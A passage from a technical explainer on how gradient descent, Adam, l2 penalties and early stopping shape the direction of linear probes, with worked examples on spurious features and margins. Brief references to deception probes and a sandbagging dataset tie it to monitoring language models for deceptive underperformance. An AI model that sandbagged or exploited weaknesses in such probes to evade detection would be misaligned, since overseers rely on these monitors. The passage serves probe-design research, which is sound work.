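Suppose there are three examples, with z-vectors A = (2, 0), B = (4, 0) and C = (0, 1), and no constant b. The constraints are 2w₁ ≥ 1, 4w₁ ≥ 1 and w₂ ≥ 1, so the shortest solution is ŵ = (½, 1), at an angle of 63° to the horizontal axis. A and C are the support vectors, with ŵ = ¼A + C. B scores 2, above the minimum of 1, so it contributes nothing to ŵ.

The first step from w = 0 weights all three examples equally, so w points along their average, which is proportional to (6, 1). B contributes most to that average because it is the longest vector. All three scores are positive after one step, so training accuracy is 100%. The table follows the direction of w from there with a step size of 0.03, calculated from the small-step limit of gradient descent.

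| Steps | Angle of w | Margin | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9° | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 26° | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 49° | 0.75 | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 57° | 0.84 | 0.0043 |
| 1 million | 60° | 0.87 | 0.00004 |
| 100 million | 61° | 0.88 | 0.0000004 |
| Limit | 63° | 0.89 | 0 |

By step 1,000, the factor σ(−w·z) has fallen from 0.5 to 0.10 for C, 0.022 for A and 0.0005 for B. B now contributes almost nothing to the gradient, while C, the shortest vector, contributes the most and turns w upwards.

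The direction changes by 54 degrees in total, while training accuracy stays perfect. The probe would misclassify a new example with z = (−1, 1) at step 100 but classify it correctly at step 1,000.

### How slowly the direction converges

Soudry and colleagues derived the rates from the formula for w(t). For almost every dataset, the distance between w/‖w‖ and its limit falls as 1/ln t, and so does the gap between the current margin and the largest possible one. Halving that distance requires roughly squaring the number of steps, from a thousand to a million and then to a trillion. In the three-point example, halving the 2.3 degrees that remain after 100 million steps would take more than 100 trillion steps. The loss falls faster, as 1/t, so a probe trained for a few thousand steps may still be well short of its limit even if its loss has stopped changing visibly.

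Han Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, argues that these rates are too pessimistic for early training. He simulated gradient descent on sets of 50 points in the plane and counted the steps until the cosine between w and the maximum-margin direction reached 0.999, an angle of 2.6 degrees. This took only 195 steps when the margin was 0.1 and 115 when it was 0.5.

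This speed seems to depend on the datasets. The step size was about 0.001 and no point was longer than 1, so w could move by at most about 0.2 in 195 steps. Every score was still close to zero and every example had nearly the same weight in the gradient, so w pointed roughly along the average of the zᵢ, as it does after the first step in the three-point example. For w to be within 2.6 degrees of the maximum-margin direction, the average must already have been close to that direction. In the three-point example, the average is 54 degrees from the maximum-margin direction, and w is still 14 degrees from it after 1,000 steps.

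Han Bao could prove only a much weaker early alignment for datasets in general. If all points have length at most 1 and the margin is γ, the guaranteed cosine is about γ, or √γ for favourable datasets. With γ = 0.1, even the √γ guarantee allows an angle of up to about 72 degrees.

After ordinary training, the angle between a probe and the maximum-margin direction therefore depends largely on the angle between the average direction and the maximum-margin direction. Han Bao used points in the plane, and Soudry and colleagues also used an image classifier, but neither measured this for language model activations. It is easy to check for a particular probe by fitting a hard-margin support vector machine to the same activations and taking the cosine between the two weight vectors.

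How far a probe has progressed in training depends on the step size and the scale of the activations as well as the number of steps. Multiplying every activation by 10 has the same effect on the scores as multiplying the step size by 100, because the activations enter both the weight update and the score. Two probes trained for 1,000 steps on differently scaled activations can therefore be at very different stages of training.

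### Why validation loss can rise while accuracy improves

On separable data, a rise in validation loss can be a misleading signal to stop training, although it is a common one. The maximum-margin classifier labels every training example correctly but usually gets some validation examples wrong. As w grows, the scores of those examples become more negative, and the logistic loss on a badly misclassified example is roughly the size of its score. Soudry and colleagues proved that if the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually grows at least as fast as ln t.

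The effect appears in the three-point example with two validation examples, whose z-vectors are (−1, 1) and (−4, 1). At step 100 the probe gets both wrong, and the average validation loss is 2.1. At step 1,000 it gets the first one right, but the loss has risen to 3.0. At step 10,000 it still gets only the second one wrong, and the loss is 3.8. Almost all of the loss comes from the second example, which every probe along this path gets wrong.

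Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Training error had reached zero by epoch 2,000. The theorem doesn't cover training a whole deep network, so this is only an analogy. They advise tracking the error rate instead of the loss. AUROC would also work for a probe, since it depends on the direction of w but not its length.

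The validation examples in these results come from the same distribution as the training examples. A wider margin on the training data need not help on data from a different distribution, especially if the margin comes from a spurious feature.

### Step size, momentum and the shape of the loss

On separable data, larger steps speed up training without changing the boundary that gradient descent converges to. The maximum-margin result holds for any constant step size, according to *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (2024). This includes steps so large that the loss goes up and down during training, which *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) studies. If the data are not separable, no maximum-margin classifier exists and the loss reaches its minimum at finite weights. Steps that are too large make that minimum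 unstable, so gradient descent may never settle there.

Some recent methods make the loss fall much faster than 1/t. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026) proves that a constant step size of 1/ε reduces the loss to ε in a number of steps that grows only as a power of ln(1/ε). *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) makes the loss fall exponentially by increasing the step size on a fixed schedule.

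Those two results concern the loss, but bigger steps can also make the direction of w converge faster. Gradient descent is slow because the support vectors' contribution to the gradient shrinks as 1/t, so w lengthens only as ln t and its early errors affect its direction for a long time. Normalised gradient descent removes this slowdown by dividing each step by the size of the gradient, and the gap to the largest margin then falls as 1/t. Momentum and random mini-batches left the limiting direction unchanged in Soudry and colleagues' experiments, and later work proved this for stochastic gradient descent.

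The direction gradient descent converges to depends on the tail of the loss function, meaning how the loss behaves at large scores. With an exponential tail, an example twice as far from the boundary as the nearest ones loses its influence entirely in the long run. If the slope of the loss instead shrank as 1/s³ for a score s, that example would always have one-eighth of the influence of a nearest example, so it would continue to affect the direction. This is why losses with polynomial tails don't lead to the maximum-margin classifier. Squared loss, by contrast, reaches its minimum at a finite score. When there are more dimensions than examples, gradient descent on squared loss from w = 0 converges to the shortest vector that fits the labels exactly, which is Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y if the examples are linearly independent.

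### Adam maximises a different margin first

Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers for neural networks, changes the limit or at least postpones it. It keeps a running average m of each entry of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and changes each weight by

η m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. While the gradient is much larger than ε, the ratio is close to +1 or −1, so every weight changes by about η however large or small its own gradient is. In the three-point example, Adam starts by increasing both weights equally, at 45 degrees, where gradient descent starts at 9.

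*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that, without ε, Adam converges to a classifier that maximises the smallest score divided by the largest absolute weight, whereas gradient descent maximises the smallest score divided by the length of w. Increasing a small weight to match the largest one doesn't increase Adam's divisor, so Adam tends to spread the probe's weight over many entries of the activation. Adam's solution also depends on the coordinate axes. If all the activations are rotated, gradient descent from w = 0 finds a rotated solution that makes the same predictions, but Adam's predictions can change.

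When ε is above zero, Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent, because the gradients shrink until ε dominates the denominator. In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) worked out how long this takes when Adam uses the whole training set at each step and the step size falls as 1/(t+1)ᵃ. When a is between 1/3 and 1, the updates become proportional to the gradient after a number of steps that grows only as a power of ln(1/ε), but the classifier still nearly maximises Adam's margin at that point. Getting within a fixed distance of the largest ordinary margin takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε, and PyTorch's default ε is 10⁻⁸. If the step size falls as 1/t, this number is exponential in a power of 1/ε.

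The delay arises because the first phase leaves w with a length of order ln(1/ε). To change direction after the switch, w has to move a comparable distance, and it then moves as slowly as in gradient descent.

Fan and Szepesvári tested this on eight synthetic datasets, each with 64 points in 128 dimensions, using step sizes that fell as 1/√t. With ε = 10⁻¹¹, the smallest value they tried, 83% of the gap between the two kinds of solution remained even after the updates were strongly gradient-like. A probe trained with Adam under these conditions would in practice stop near Adam's own solution, although under the theorem it would eventually move away.

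Their analysis doesn't extend to constant step sizes or mini-batches, which are both common in probe training. Batching can make a large difference to which classifier Adam converges to. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, given one example at a time, converges to the ordinary maximum-margin classifier. On other datasets, it maximises a margin whose definition depends on the data.

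*From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) contrasts gradient descent with an idealised version of Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices. The idealised Muon favours a margin measured by the matrix's largest singular value, while gradient descent favours one measured by the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The two measures are the same for a probe with a single weight vector, so the distinction matters only for probes with several outputs.

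### Rescaling the features

The maximum-margin boundary depends on how each feature is scaled. Soudry and colleagues built a two-dimensional dataset with support vectors (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) in one class and their negatives in the other. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 1), which weights both features equally. They then multiplied the second feature by 20 and trained again. Gradient descent converged towards the new maximum-margin direction, while Adam had not reached it after two million epochs.

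For those four points alone, the points nearest the boundary after rescaling are (1.5, 10) and its mirror image, and ŵ has the direction of (1.5, 10). One unit of the original second feature is now 20 units, so the weights in the original units are in the ratio 1.5 to 200. The classifier used both features equally before rescaling and now relies almost entirely on the second, though the data contain the same information.

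A small weight on a large feature produces a large score. Dividing each entry of the activation by its standard deviation, as Yoo and Skapars did before fitting their deception probes, therefore changes which boundary has the largest margin, as well as speeding up training. It gives entries that vary little as much chance to influence the probe as entries that vary a lot. Multiplying every entry by the same number changes neither the largest-margin boundary nor the relative influence of the entries.

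### What an ℓ2 penalty changes

Many probes come from a standard logistic regression solver instead of a hand-written gradient descent loop, and these solvers often penalise long weight vectors. The version in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, applies an ℓ2 penalty unless the user turns it off. It minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ln(1 + exp(−w·zᵢ)),

with C = 1 by default and no penalty on b. Since the first term grows with the length of w, the minimum is now finite even on separable data. It is also unique, so any algorithm that converges finds the same direction. Neither the choice of optimiser nor extra training time matters once the solver has converged.

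The penalised solution is generally not the maximum-margin classifier. Soudry and colleagues note that Rosset and others had already shown that its direction approaches the maximum-margin one only as the penalty shrinks to zero. In the three-point example, without a constant b, C = 1 gives w = (0.67, 0.40), at an angle of 31 degrees, which is less than halfway from the average direction to the limit of 63 degrees. Weakening the penalty to C = 1,000 gives 58 degrees. A strong penalty keeps the scores small, so distant examples still influence w, much as they do early in unpenalised training.

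The strength of the penalty at the default C = 1 depends on the scale of the activations and the number of training examples. Multiplying the activations by 10 weakens the penalty as much as multiplying C by 100. Adding examples also weakens it, because the loss is summed over examples and the penalty isn't. The three points above have squared lengths of 1, 4 and 16, while a standardised activation with 4,096 entries has a squared length of about 4,096 on average, so C = 1 may be a much weaker penalty for a typical probe than it is in this example. Probes described in two papers as "logistic regression with default settings" may therefore be quite different if only one paper used standardised activations.

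Without the penalty, the loss on separable data again has no minimum, so the solver stops when it reaches its iteration limit or when the gradient falls below a tolerance. The direction it returns depends on those settings and on the algorithm. Scikit-learn's default is a quasi-Newton method, which also uses estimates of the loss's curvature. The theorem about gradient descent doesn't cover that method, so a researcher would need to check the result directly before calling it a maximum-margin probe.

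## Why can the maximum-margin boundary rely on a spurious feature?

Suppose one feature agrees with the label on every training example and every target example, while a second agrees with it on only 90% of the training examples. A probe that used only the first feature would make no mistakes on either dataset. Gradient descent on separable data tends towards the maximum-margin classifier, which ignores the second feature in the simplest version of this problem.

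### The puzzle

Let the transferable feature equal the label y. Let the spurious feature equal 10y for the majority of examples and −10y for the minority. The vectors zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ then take only two values, (1, 10) and (1, −10), and the constraints on the weights are

w₁ + 10w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − 10w₂ ≥ 1.

Adding the majority and minority constraints gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the shortest solution is w = (1, 0), which gives the spurious feature no weight. A single minority example is enough, because extra majority examples only repeat the same constraint. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) makes a similar observation about a two-dimensional example, but warns that the guarantee disappears once the labels are noisy and the features are mixed.

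Real classifiers often rely on spurious features. Image classifiers, for example, use the background even when the object's shape fully determines the label. Earlier explanations assumed that the transferable feature was noisy or harder to learn than the spurious one. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) ruled these out by studying only easy tasks, in which the transferable features determine the label perfectly and have the same distribution in the source and target data. The spurious feature takes two values, is independent of the transferable features within each class, and lies in a direction orthogonal to theirs.

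Nagarajan and colleagues trained a maximum-margin classifier to distinguish handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, after turning each image into 50,000 random features so that the training data were linearly separable. They added one more feature, equal to 100 or −100, which was correlated with the label in the source data and always had the wrong sign in the target data. The classifier still failed, and its accuracy on the target data fell further as they strengthened the correlation in the source data.

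### Geometric skew

Unlike the four-point case, the digit data have thousands of other dimensions, which a classifier can use to fit individual examples. Nagarajan and colleagues fitted maximum-margin classifiers to the digits without the spurious feature and found that the weight vector grew longer as they added training examples, as it also did on CIFAR-10 photographs. They didn't explain the growth, but suspected that larger samples contain more rare and difficult examples.

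Let w_all be the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1 without using the spurious feature, and let w_min be the shortest one that does this for the minority alone. (Here "margin" means the score w·zᵢ, not the distance to the boundary.) Since the minority is small, w_min is much shorter than w_all. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap a geometric skew. Because of it, a classifier can fit the data with a shorter weight vector if it uses the spurious feature for the majority and the other dimensions to correct the minority. The maximum-margin classifier has the shortest weight vector that fits the data, so it tends to use the spurious feature.

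### A calculation with 100 examples

We can see the effect exactly by adding noise to the four-point case. There are now 100 examples, 90 in the majority and 10 in the minority. The transferable feature still has size 1 and the spurious feature size 10. Each example also has its own noise vector, which has squared length 300 and is orthogonal to both features and to the other noise vectors.

The maximum-margin weight vector is a sum of the zᵢ with non-negative coefficients. By symmetry, all majority examples have the same coefficient, a, and all minority examples have the same coefficient, b. This gives

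- transferable weight: 90a + 10b
- spurious weight: 10(90a − 10b) = 900a − 100b
- contribution of an example's own noise to its margin: 300a in the majority, 300b in the minority.

The spurious feature has size 10, so it adds 9,000a − 1,000b to each majority margin and subtracts the same amount from each minority margin. If every example is a support vector, all the margins equal 1:

9,390a − 990b = 1

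−8,910a + 1,310b = 1

The solution is a = 0.00066 and b = 0.00526. Both are positive, so the optimality conditions hold and this is the maximum-margin classifier. Each score breaks down as follows.

| Contribution to the score | Majority, training | Minority, training | Minority, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transferable feature | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Spurious feature | 0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
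| Own noise | 0.20 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.58 |

The classifier fits the minority training examples by memorising their noise. Each example's own noise adds 1.58 to its score, which outweighs the −0.69 from the spurious feature. A new minority example has noise in a new direction, where the weights are zero, so it scores −0.58 and the classifier gets it wrong. New majority examples score 0.80, so it classifies them correctly. Accuracy is therefore 100% on the training data, 90% on new source data, and 10% on target data in which the proportions are reversed.

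Because every margin is 1, the squared norm of w is the sum of the coefficients, 90a + 10b = 0.11. Using the transferable feature alone would require a weight of 1, giving a squared norm of 1. The spurious feature is large, so a weight of 0.1 is enough for a contribution of 1 and adds only 0.01 to the squared norm. Memorising a single example adds 1/300, so memorising ten adds about 0.03.

The same example shows why fitting more data takes a longer weight vector. Without the spurious feature, n examples each have the coefficient 1/(n + 300), and the squared norm is n/(n + 300). That is 0.032 for the 10 minority examples and 0.25 for all 100. Memorising takes a shorter weight vector when there are few examples, but as n grows, the solution puts more weight on the transferable feature because that helps fit all the examples at once.

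### How much the classifier must use the spurious feature

The proof by Nagarajan and colleagues turns this cost comparison into a lower bound. Start with a classifier in which the spurious feature, of size B, contributes 1 to each majority margin and −1 to each minority margin. Adding 2w_min brings the minority margins up to 1. (This requires that w_min doesn't misclassify the majority, which holds here.) The squared norm is

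1/B² + 4‖w_min‖²,

or 0.01 + 0.129 = 0.139 in the example. The maximum-margin classifier can't be longer than this. But if its spurious feature contributes only s to the majority margins, the other features must supply the remaining 1 − s, which takes a norm of at least (1 − s)‖w_all‖. With ‖w_all‖ = 0.5, it follows that s is at least 0.25. The true value is 0.69, and Nagarajan and colleagues say that they did not intend their bounds to be tight.

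They also prove an upper bound of ‖w_all‖/‖w_min‖ − 1. If the minority is as costly to fit as the whole dataset, this is zero and the classifier doesn't use the spurious feature at all. A geometric skew is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for the maximum-margin classifier to fail on these easy tasks. (Stopping gradient descent early can add a reliance on the spurious feature even without a skew.)

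Changing one quantity at a time in the 100-example calculation shows what the failure depends on.

| Change | Transferable contribution | Spurious contribution to majority margin | Score of a new minority example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.11 | 0.69 | −0.58 |
| Minority of 30 instead of 10 | 0.22 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| Spurious feature of size 1 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Transferable feature of size 3 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
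| 900 majority and 100 minority examples | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| No noise directions | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Collecting ten times as much data makes the boundary rely less on the spurious feature, even though the correlation stays at 90%, because a classifier that uses the feature must now memorise 100 minority examples instead of 10. Shrinking the spurious feature also reduces this reliance, although the feature predicts the label just as well as before.

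### Below chance without more parameters than examples

The calculation assumes more dimensions than examples and perfectly orthogonal noise directions. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result without either assumption. In its model, each example consists of the label itself, a spurious feature of size B, and d − 2 entries of independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The spurious feature has the wrong sign in k of the n training examples.

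Their first theorem says that the spurious feature contributes more to the majority margins than the transferable feature does, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), if

- n is larger than some constant
- k is less than n/10
- d is at least C₁k ln(3n)
- B is larger than C₂√(d/k).

C₁ and C₂ are constants that don't depend on the dataset. The first three conditions make the minority small and easy to memorise, and the last lets the classifier use the spurious feature with a small weight norm. When the conclusion holds, the score of a new minority example is centred below zero, so accuracy on such examples is at most 50%. This is stronger than showing that the spurious weight is positive, because a classifier can give a spurious feature some weight and still label every target example correctly.

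Random noise lets the classifier memorise the minority examples, raising their margins a lot while changing the majority's much less. One way to do this is to add up the noise vectors of the k minority examples, each multiplied by its label, and use a multiple of the sum as weights. Each minority example's own noise has a squared length of about d, so its margin rises by about d times the multiple. For a majority example, the products of its noise with the minority noise vectors are random and mostly cancel, so its margin changes by about √(kd) times the multiple. With d = 300 and k = 10, the multiple is scaled by about 300 for a minority example and 55 for a majority example.

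The third condition compares the number of dimensions, d, with the number of minority examples, k, not with n. A corollary shows that the failure can occur when d is smaller than n. Puli and colleagues demonstrated this by training a logistic regression on 1,000 examples in 300 dimensions, with B = 10 and a 90% correlation between the spurious feature and the label. The classifier reached 100% training accuracy, but even after 50,000 epochs its accuracy was under 40% on target data where the correlation was 10%. It classified about 90% of new majority examples correctly, but only about 30% of new minority ones.

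This means that a probe can rely on a spurious feature even when there are more training examples than activation entries. A dataset of 10,000 prompts may contain only 100 that contradict the feature, and a probe with 4,096 weights could easily memorise them. But the theorem assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction. Language model activations vary mostly along far fewer directions than they have entries, which could make memorising harder.

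### Losses that favour equal margins

If a probe relies on the spurious feature during training, majority examples tend to have larger margins than minority ones. The logistic loss permits this, since it keeps falling as any margin grows. Puli and colleagues proposed losses that fall until the margin reaches some threshold and then rise again, so that training pulls all the margins towards the same value. The simplest adds a penalty on the squared score:

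ln(1 + exp(−m)) + λm²,

where m is the example's margin and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Pezeshki and colleagues had introduced this loss in 2021 under the name spectral decoupling, with a different justification.

Puli and colleagues proved that, in their model with fewer dimensions than examples, a classifier with exactly equal margins must use only the transferable feature. Requiring equal margins gives one equation per example and one unknown weight per dimension, so there are more equations than unknowns. Using the transferable feature alone satisfies every equation, and with random noise no other solution does. In their simulation, one of the new losses achieved near-perfect target accuracy.

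Puli and colleagues also trained networks on three benchmarks with known spurious features. In Waterbirds, the background correlates with the type of bird. In CelebA, sex correlates with hair colour. In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and mentions of certain demographic groups correlate with the label. They divided the test data into groups by label and spurious feature, and reported the accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy. The table gives the range over four equal-margin losses, with two training runs each.

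| Benchmark | Logistic loss | Equal-margin losses | Logistic loss, no group labels | Equal-margin losses, no group labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

None of the methods used group labels for training. For the first two columns of results, Puli and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose the hyperparameters and when to stop. For the last two, they didn't use them, which is closer to the situation of someone who doesn't know the spurious feature. The equal-margin losses did better in every case, though the worst group had an error rate of at least 17%.

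These gains may not carry over to a linear probe trained on a small dataset. The proof assumes more examples than dimensions, and Puli and colleagues acknowledge that equal-margin solutions are otherwise not unique. In the 100-example calculation, every training margin is already exactly 1, and the classifier still relies on the spurious feature. An equal-margin loss wouldn't change the classifier's direction, because gradient descent from w = 0 always produces a weighted sum of the training activations, and when these are linearly independent, only one such direction gives every example the same margin. The networks in the benchmarks can also change their internal features during training, which a probe can't do.

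### Directions with high variance

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, describe the same preference in terms of principal components. Let λₖ be the variance of the data along component k, and let vₖ be the standard deviation of the part of the score that comes from that component. The squared norm of the weights is then

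Σₖ vₖ²/λₖ.

A component with a variance of 100 can contribute as much to the score as one with a variance of 1 while adding only a hundredth as much to the squared norm of the weights. The maximum-margin classifier minimises this norm, so it will tend to use a spurious feature that lies along a high-variance component. An ℓ2 penalty has the same effect because it also penalises squared norm.

As a remedy, they propose whitening, which rotates and rescales the data so that its components are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. Whitening is closely related to making the margins equal, because the maximum-margin classifier on whitened data minimises the average squared margin while keeping every margin at 1 or more, and so penalises margins above 1.

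Holstege and colleagues trained linear probes on the final layer of networks they had fine-tuned for each task. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points compared with no preprocessing, and improved it significantly on CelebA. Standardising each entry separately did about 10 points worse than no preprocessing on Waterbirds, perhaps because it leaves the correlations between entries in place.

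When there are more dimensions than examples, exact whitening has the same limitation as equal-margin losses. According to the formula that Holstege and colleagues derive for their simulated data, it would leave the 100-example classifier unchanged if both labels were equally common in each group. They instead whiten with a covariance estimate that corrects for small samples, which helped considerably in their simulations even when dimensions outnumbered examples.

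### When the maximum margin generalises well

Other theorems show that a maximum-margin classifier can fit noisy training data perfectly and still make few errors on new data, which is known as benign overfitting. Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, study data of the form x = yμ + q, where μ is a fixed vector and q is random noise. If the noise has variance 1 in each of d dimensions, the error rate on new examples is at most

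exp(−C n‖μ‖⁴ / (n‖μ‖² + d))

with high probability, for some constant C. The result requires d to be at least of order n², so there must be far more dimensions than examples, and μ must not be too short. Under these conditions every training example is a support vector, as in the 100-example calculation.

If we remove the spurious feature from that calculation, overfitting is benign, but only when the transferable feature is strong enough. If the transferable feature has size 3, it contributes 0.75 to each training margin and the example's own noise contributes 0.25. A new example scores 0.75 plus a random term from its noise. If that noise is Gaussian with variance 1 in each of 300 dimensions, the random term has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so errors are extremely rare. If the transferable feature has size 1, the mean score is 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.43, and about 28%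 of new examples are misclassified.

The two sets of theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions. Cao and colleagues assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data, and that μ is related to the label in the same way for every example, so there is no minority for which part of μ changes sign. Puli and colleagues assume there is such a minority, and the failure they describe becomes severe when that minority becomes the majority in the target data. Good performance on held-out source data therefore doesn't rule out this failure. The 100-example classifier correctly classifies about 90% of new source examples but only about 10% of the reversed ones.

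*Malign Overfitting* (2022) gives a more pessimistic result for training data from two environments. It proves that although a classifier that ignores the spurious feature and has a good margin can exist, methods that fit the training data perfectly may be unable to learn it from a finite sample. In the paper's simulations, removing the spurious feature made it possible to fit such a classifier. According to Puli and colleagues, the spurious feature in that setting carries information about the label that the transferable feature lacks, so even the best classifier for the source data would use it. In their own setting, the maximum-margin classifier uses the spurious feature even though it adds no information about the label beyond what the transferable feature provides.

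### What has been tested on language models?

The theorems concern linear classifiers on simulated distributions, and most of the experiments use images. In the closest test on a language model, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on MultiNLI, then trained probes on its final layer for the same task. The task is to decide how the second of two sentences relates to the first, such as whether it follows from the first or contradicts it. The spurious feature is a negation word in the second sentence. Whitening made no significant difference to worst-group accuracy.

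Whitening made the probe rely on lower-variance directions, as intended, but didn't make it more robust. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature in this model, and that the task may require it. This is weak evidence about probes on current chat models, because those probes usually use activations from a middle layer of a model that hasn't been fine-tuned for the probe's task.

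None of these papers measures geometric skew in a chat model's activations. The sandbagging data would suit this measurement because a question's source benchmark almost always matches the label, and the few exceptions are the minority that a probe could memorise. A researcher could remove the direction that separates the two benchmarks, fit one hard-margin support vector machine to the exceptions and another to all the replies, and compare the lengths of the two weight vectors. If the vector for the exceptions is much shorter, a maximum-margin probe can widen its margin substantially by using the source of the question.

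## How does early stopping change what a probe learns?

Early stopping changes which classifier a probe learns, because a probe trained from zero weights passes through several quite different classifiers on its way to the maximum-margin one. If the classes are balanced, the weights first point along the difference between the class means. They then settle along the directions in which the activations vary most, and only much later along those in which they vary little.

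### The first step

At w = 0 every score is zero, so every example has the same factor, σ(0) = ½, in the gradient. The first step gives

w = (η/2n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

If half the examples are positive, with mean activation μ₊, and half are negative, with mean μ₋, this becomes

w = (η/4)(μ₊ − μ₋),

which is exactly the direction of a difference-of-means probe. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, derive this for language model activations. They were comparing ways to compute steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Their data came in pairs of one positive and one negative reply, so the classes were balanced. They warn that later steps can take the classifier well away from the mean difference, especially when there are few examples.

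With unbalanced classes, the first step also depends on the overall mean activation x̄. If a fraction π of the examples is positive, then

w = (η/2) [ 2π(1 − π)(μ₊ − μ₋) + (2π − 1)x̄ ].

Suppose 60% of the examples are positive, and x̄ is ten times as long as the mean difference and perpendicular to it. The first and second terms then have relative sizes 0.48 and 2, so w starts out 77 degrees away from the mean difference. Subtracting x̄ from every activation before training or giving the two classes equal total weight removes the second term, whatever the class balance.

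Centring can still matter when the classes are balanced. The first training step is the same with or without it, but if w has a nonzero dot product with x̄, every score shifts by the same amount. Later steps have to correct this shift by changing b or by turning w away from x̄.

Standardising the entries also changes the starting direction. In the original units, the first step then gives each entry a weight proportional to its mean difference divided by its variance. Random starting weights can hide the first step. In PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, a linear layer with one output starts by default with a weight vector of length about 0.58, however many entries the activation has. If the class means are 10 apart and η is 0.001, the first step adds a vector of length 0.0025, so the mean difference becomes visible in the weights only after hundreds of steps.

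### High-variance directions come first

The middle of training is easiest to follow with squared loss, ½(w·x − y)², on centred activations. Take one principal direction of the activations, with variance λ. Let a be the probe's weight along it, and let c be the average, over the training examples, of the label times the activation's component in that direction. Each step of gradient descent changes a to

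a + η(c − λa),

so a stops changing when it reaches c/λ. Starting from zero, its value after t steps is

a = (1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ) · c/λ.

The factor in front of c/λ is the fraction of the final weight that the probe has fitted so far. With η = 0.1 and t = 20, this fraction is 0.88 for a direction with variance 1 and 0.02 for a direction with variance 0.01.

The fitted fraction is small in low-variance directions partly because their final weights, c/λ, are large. While ηλt is well below 1, the fraction is about ηλt, so the variance cancels and the weight a is about ηtc. For balanced classes, c is half the difference between the class means along that direction. At any moment in training, directions with variance well below 1/(ηt) therefore have the weights of a difference-of-means probe, up to a common factor. Directions with variance well above 1/(ηt) already have their final weights, in which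 the mean difference is divided by the variance.

An example with two directions shows what the probe loses by stopping early. The class means are 0.1 apart along both directions, but the variance is 1 along the first and 0.01 along the second. The second direction is much more informative because the gap between the classes is larger relative to the variation. The table uses η = 0.1, assumes a normal distribution within each class, and leaves out sampling noise.

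| Steps | Fraction fitted, variance 1 | Fraction fitted, variance 0.01 | Second weight ÷ first weight | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 2.3 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 18 | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 86 | 0.79 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.79 |

Stopping after 20 steps would be a mistake here. Stopping early can still pay off on real data, because low-variance directions are also where a finite sample misleads the probe most. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, worked out the expected error for infinitely small steps. If the true weight along a direction is a*, the fitted fraction is f, and the labels carry noise of variance σ², the expected squared error of the weight is

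(1 − f)²a*² + f²σ²/(nλ).

The first term is the error from underfitting the direction, and it shrinks during training. The second is the error from fitting noise, and it grows. With 1,000 examples and σ² = 1, the second term ends at 0.001 for a direction with variance 1 and at 0.1 for one with variance 0.01. Fitting the low-variance direction completely is worthwhile if its true weight is 5, as in the table, but not if the weight is 0.1.

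Early stopping helps when the useful signal lies mostly along high-variance directions. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) finds the same pattern for kernel methods, which fit a linear model to transformed inputs. When a finite stopping time is best, the directions with the smallest eigenvalues have the most noise relative to signal, and gradient descent fits them last. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (2026) adds that the variance must differ enough between directions and that the signal must exceed a minimum strength, below which no stopping time recovers it.

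Whitened activations have the same variance in every direction. Under squared loss, the fitted fraction is then also the same in every direction, so stopping early shortens w without changing its direction. Early stopping limits how much a probe relies on low-variance directions, whereas whitening, which Holstege and colleagues tested as a remedy for spurious features, increases that reliance.

The formula for the fitted fraction is exact only for squared loss, but it describes the start of logistic training well. For scores s near zero, the logistic loss is almost equal to

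⅛(s − 2y)² + a constant,

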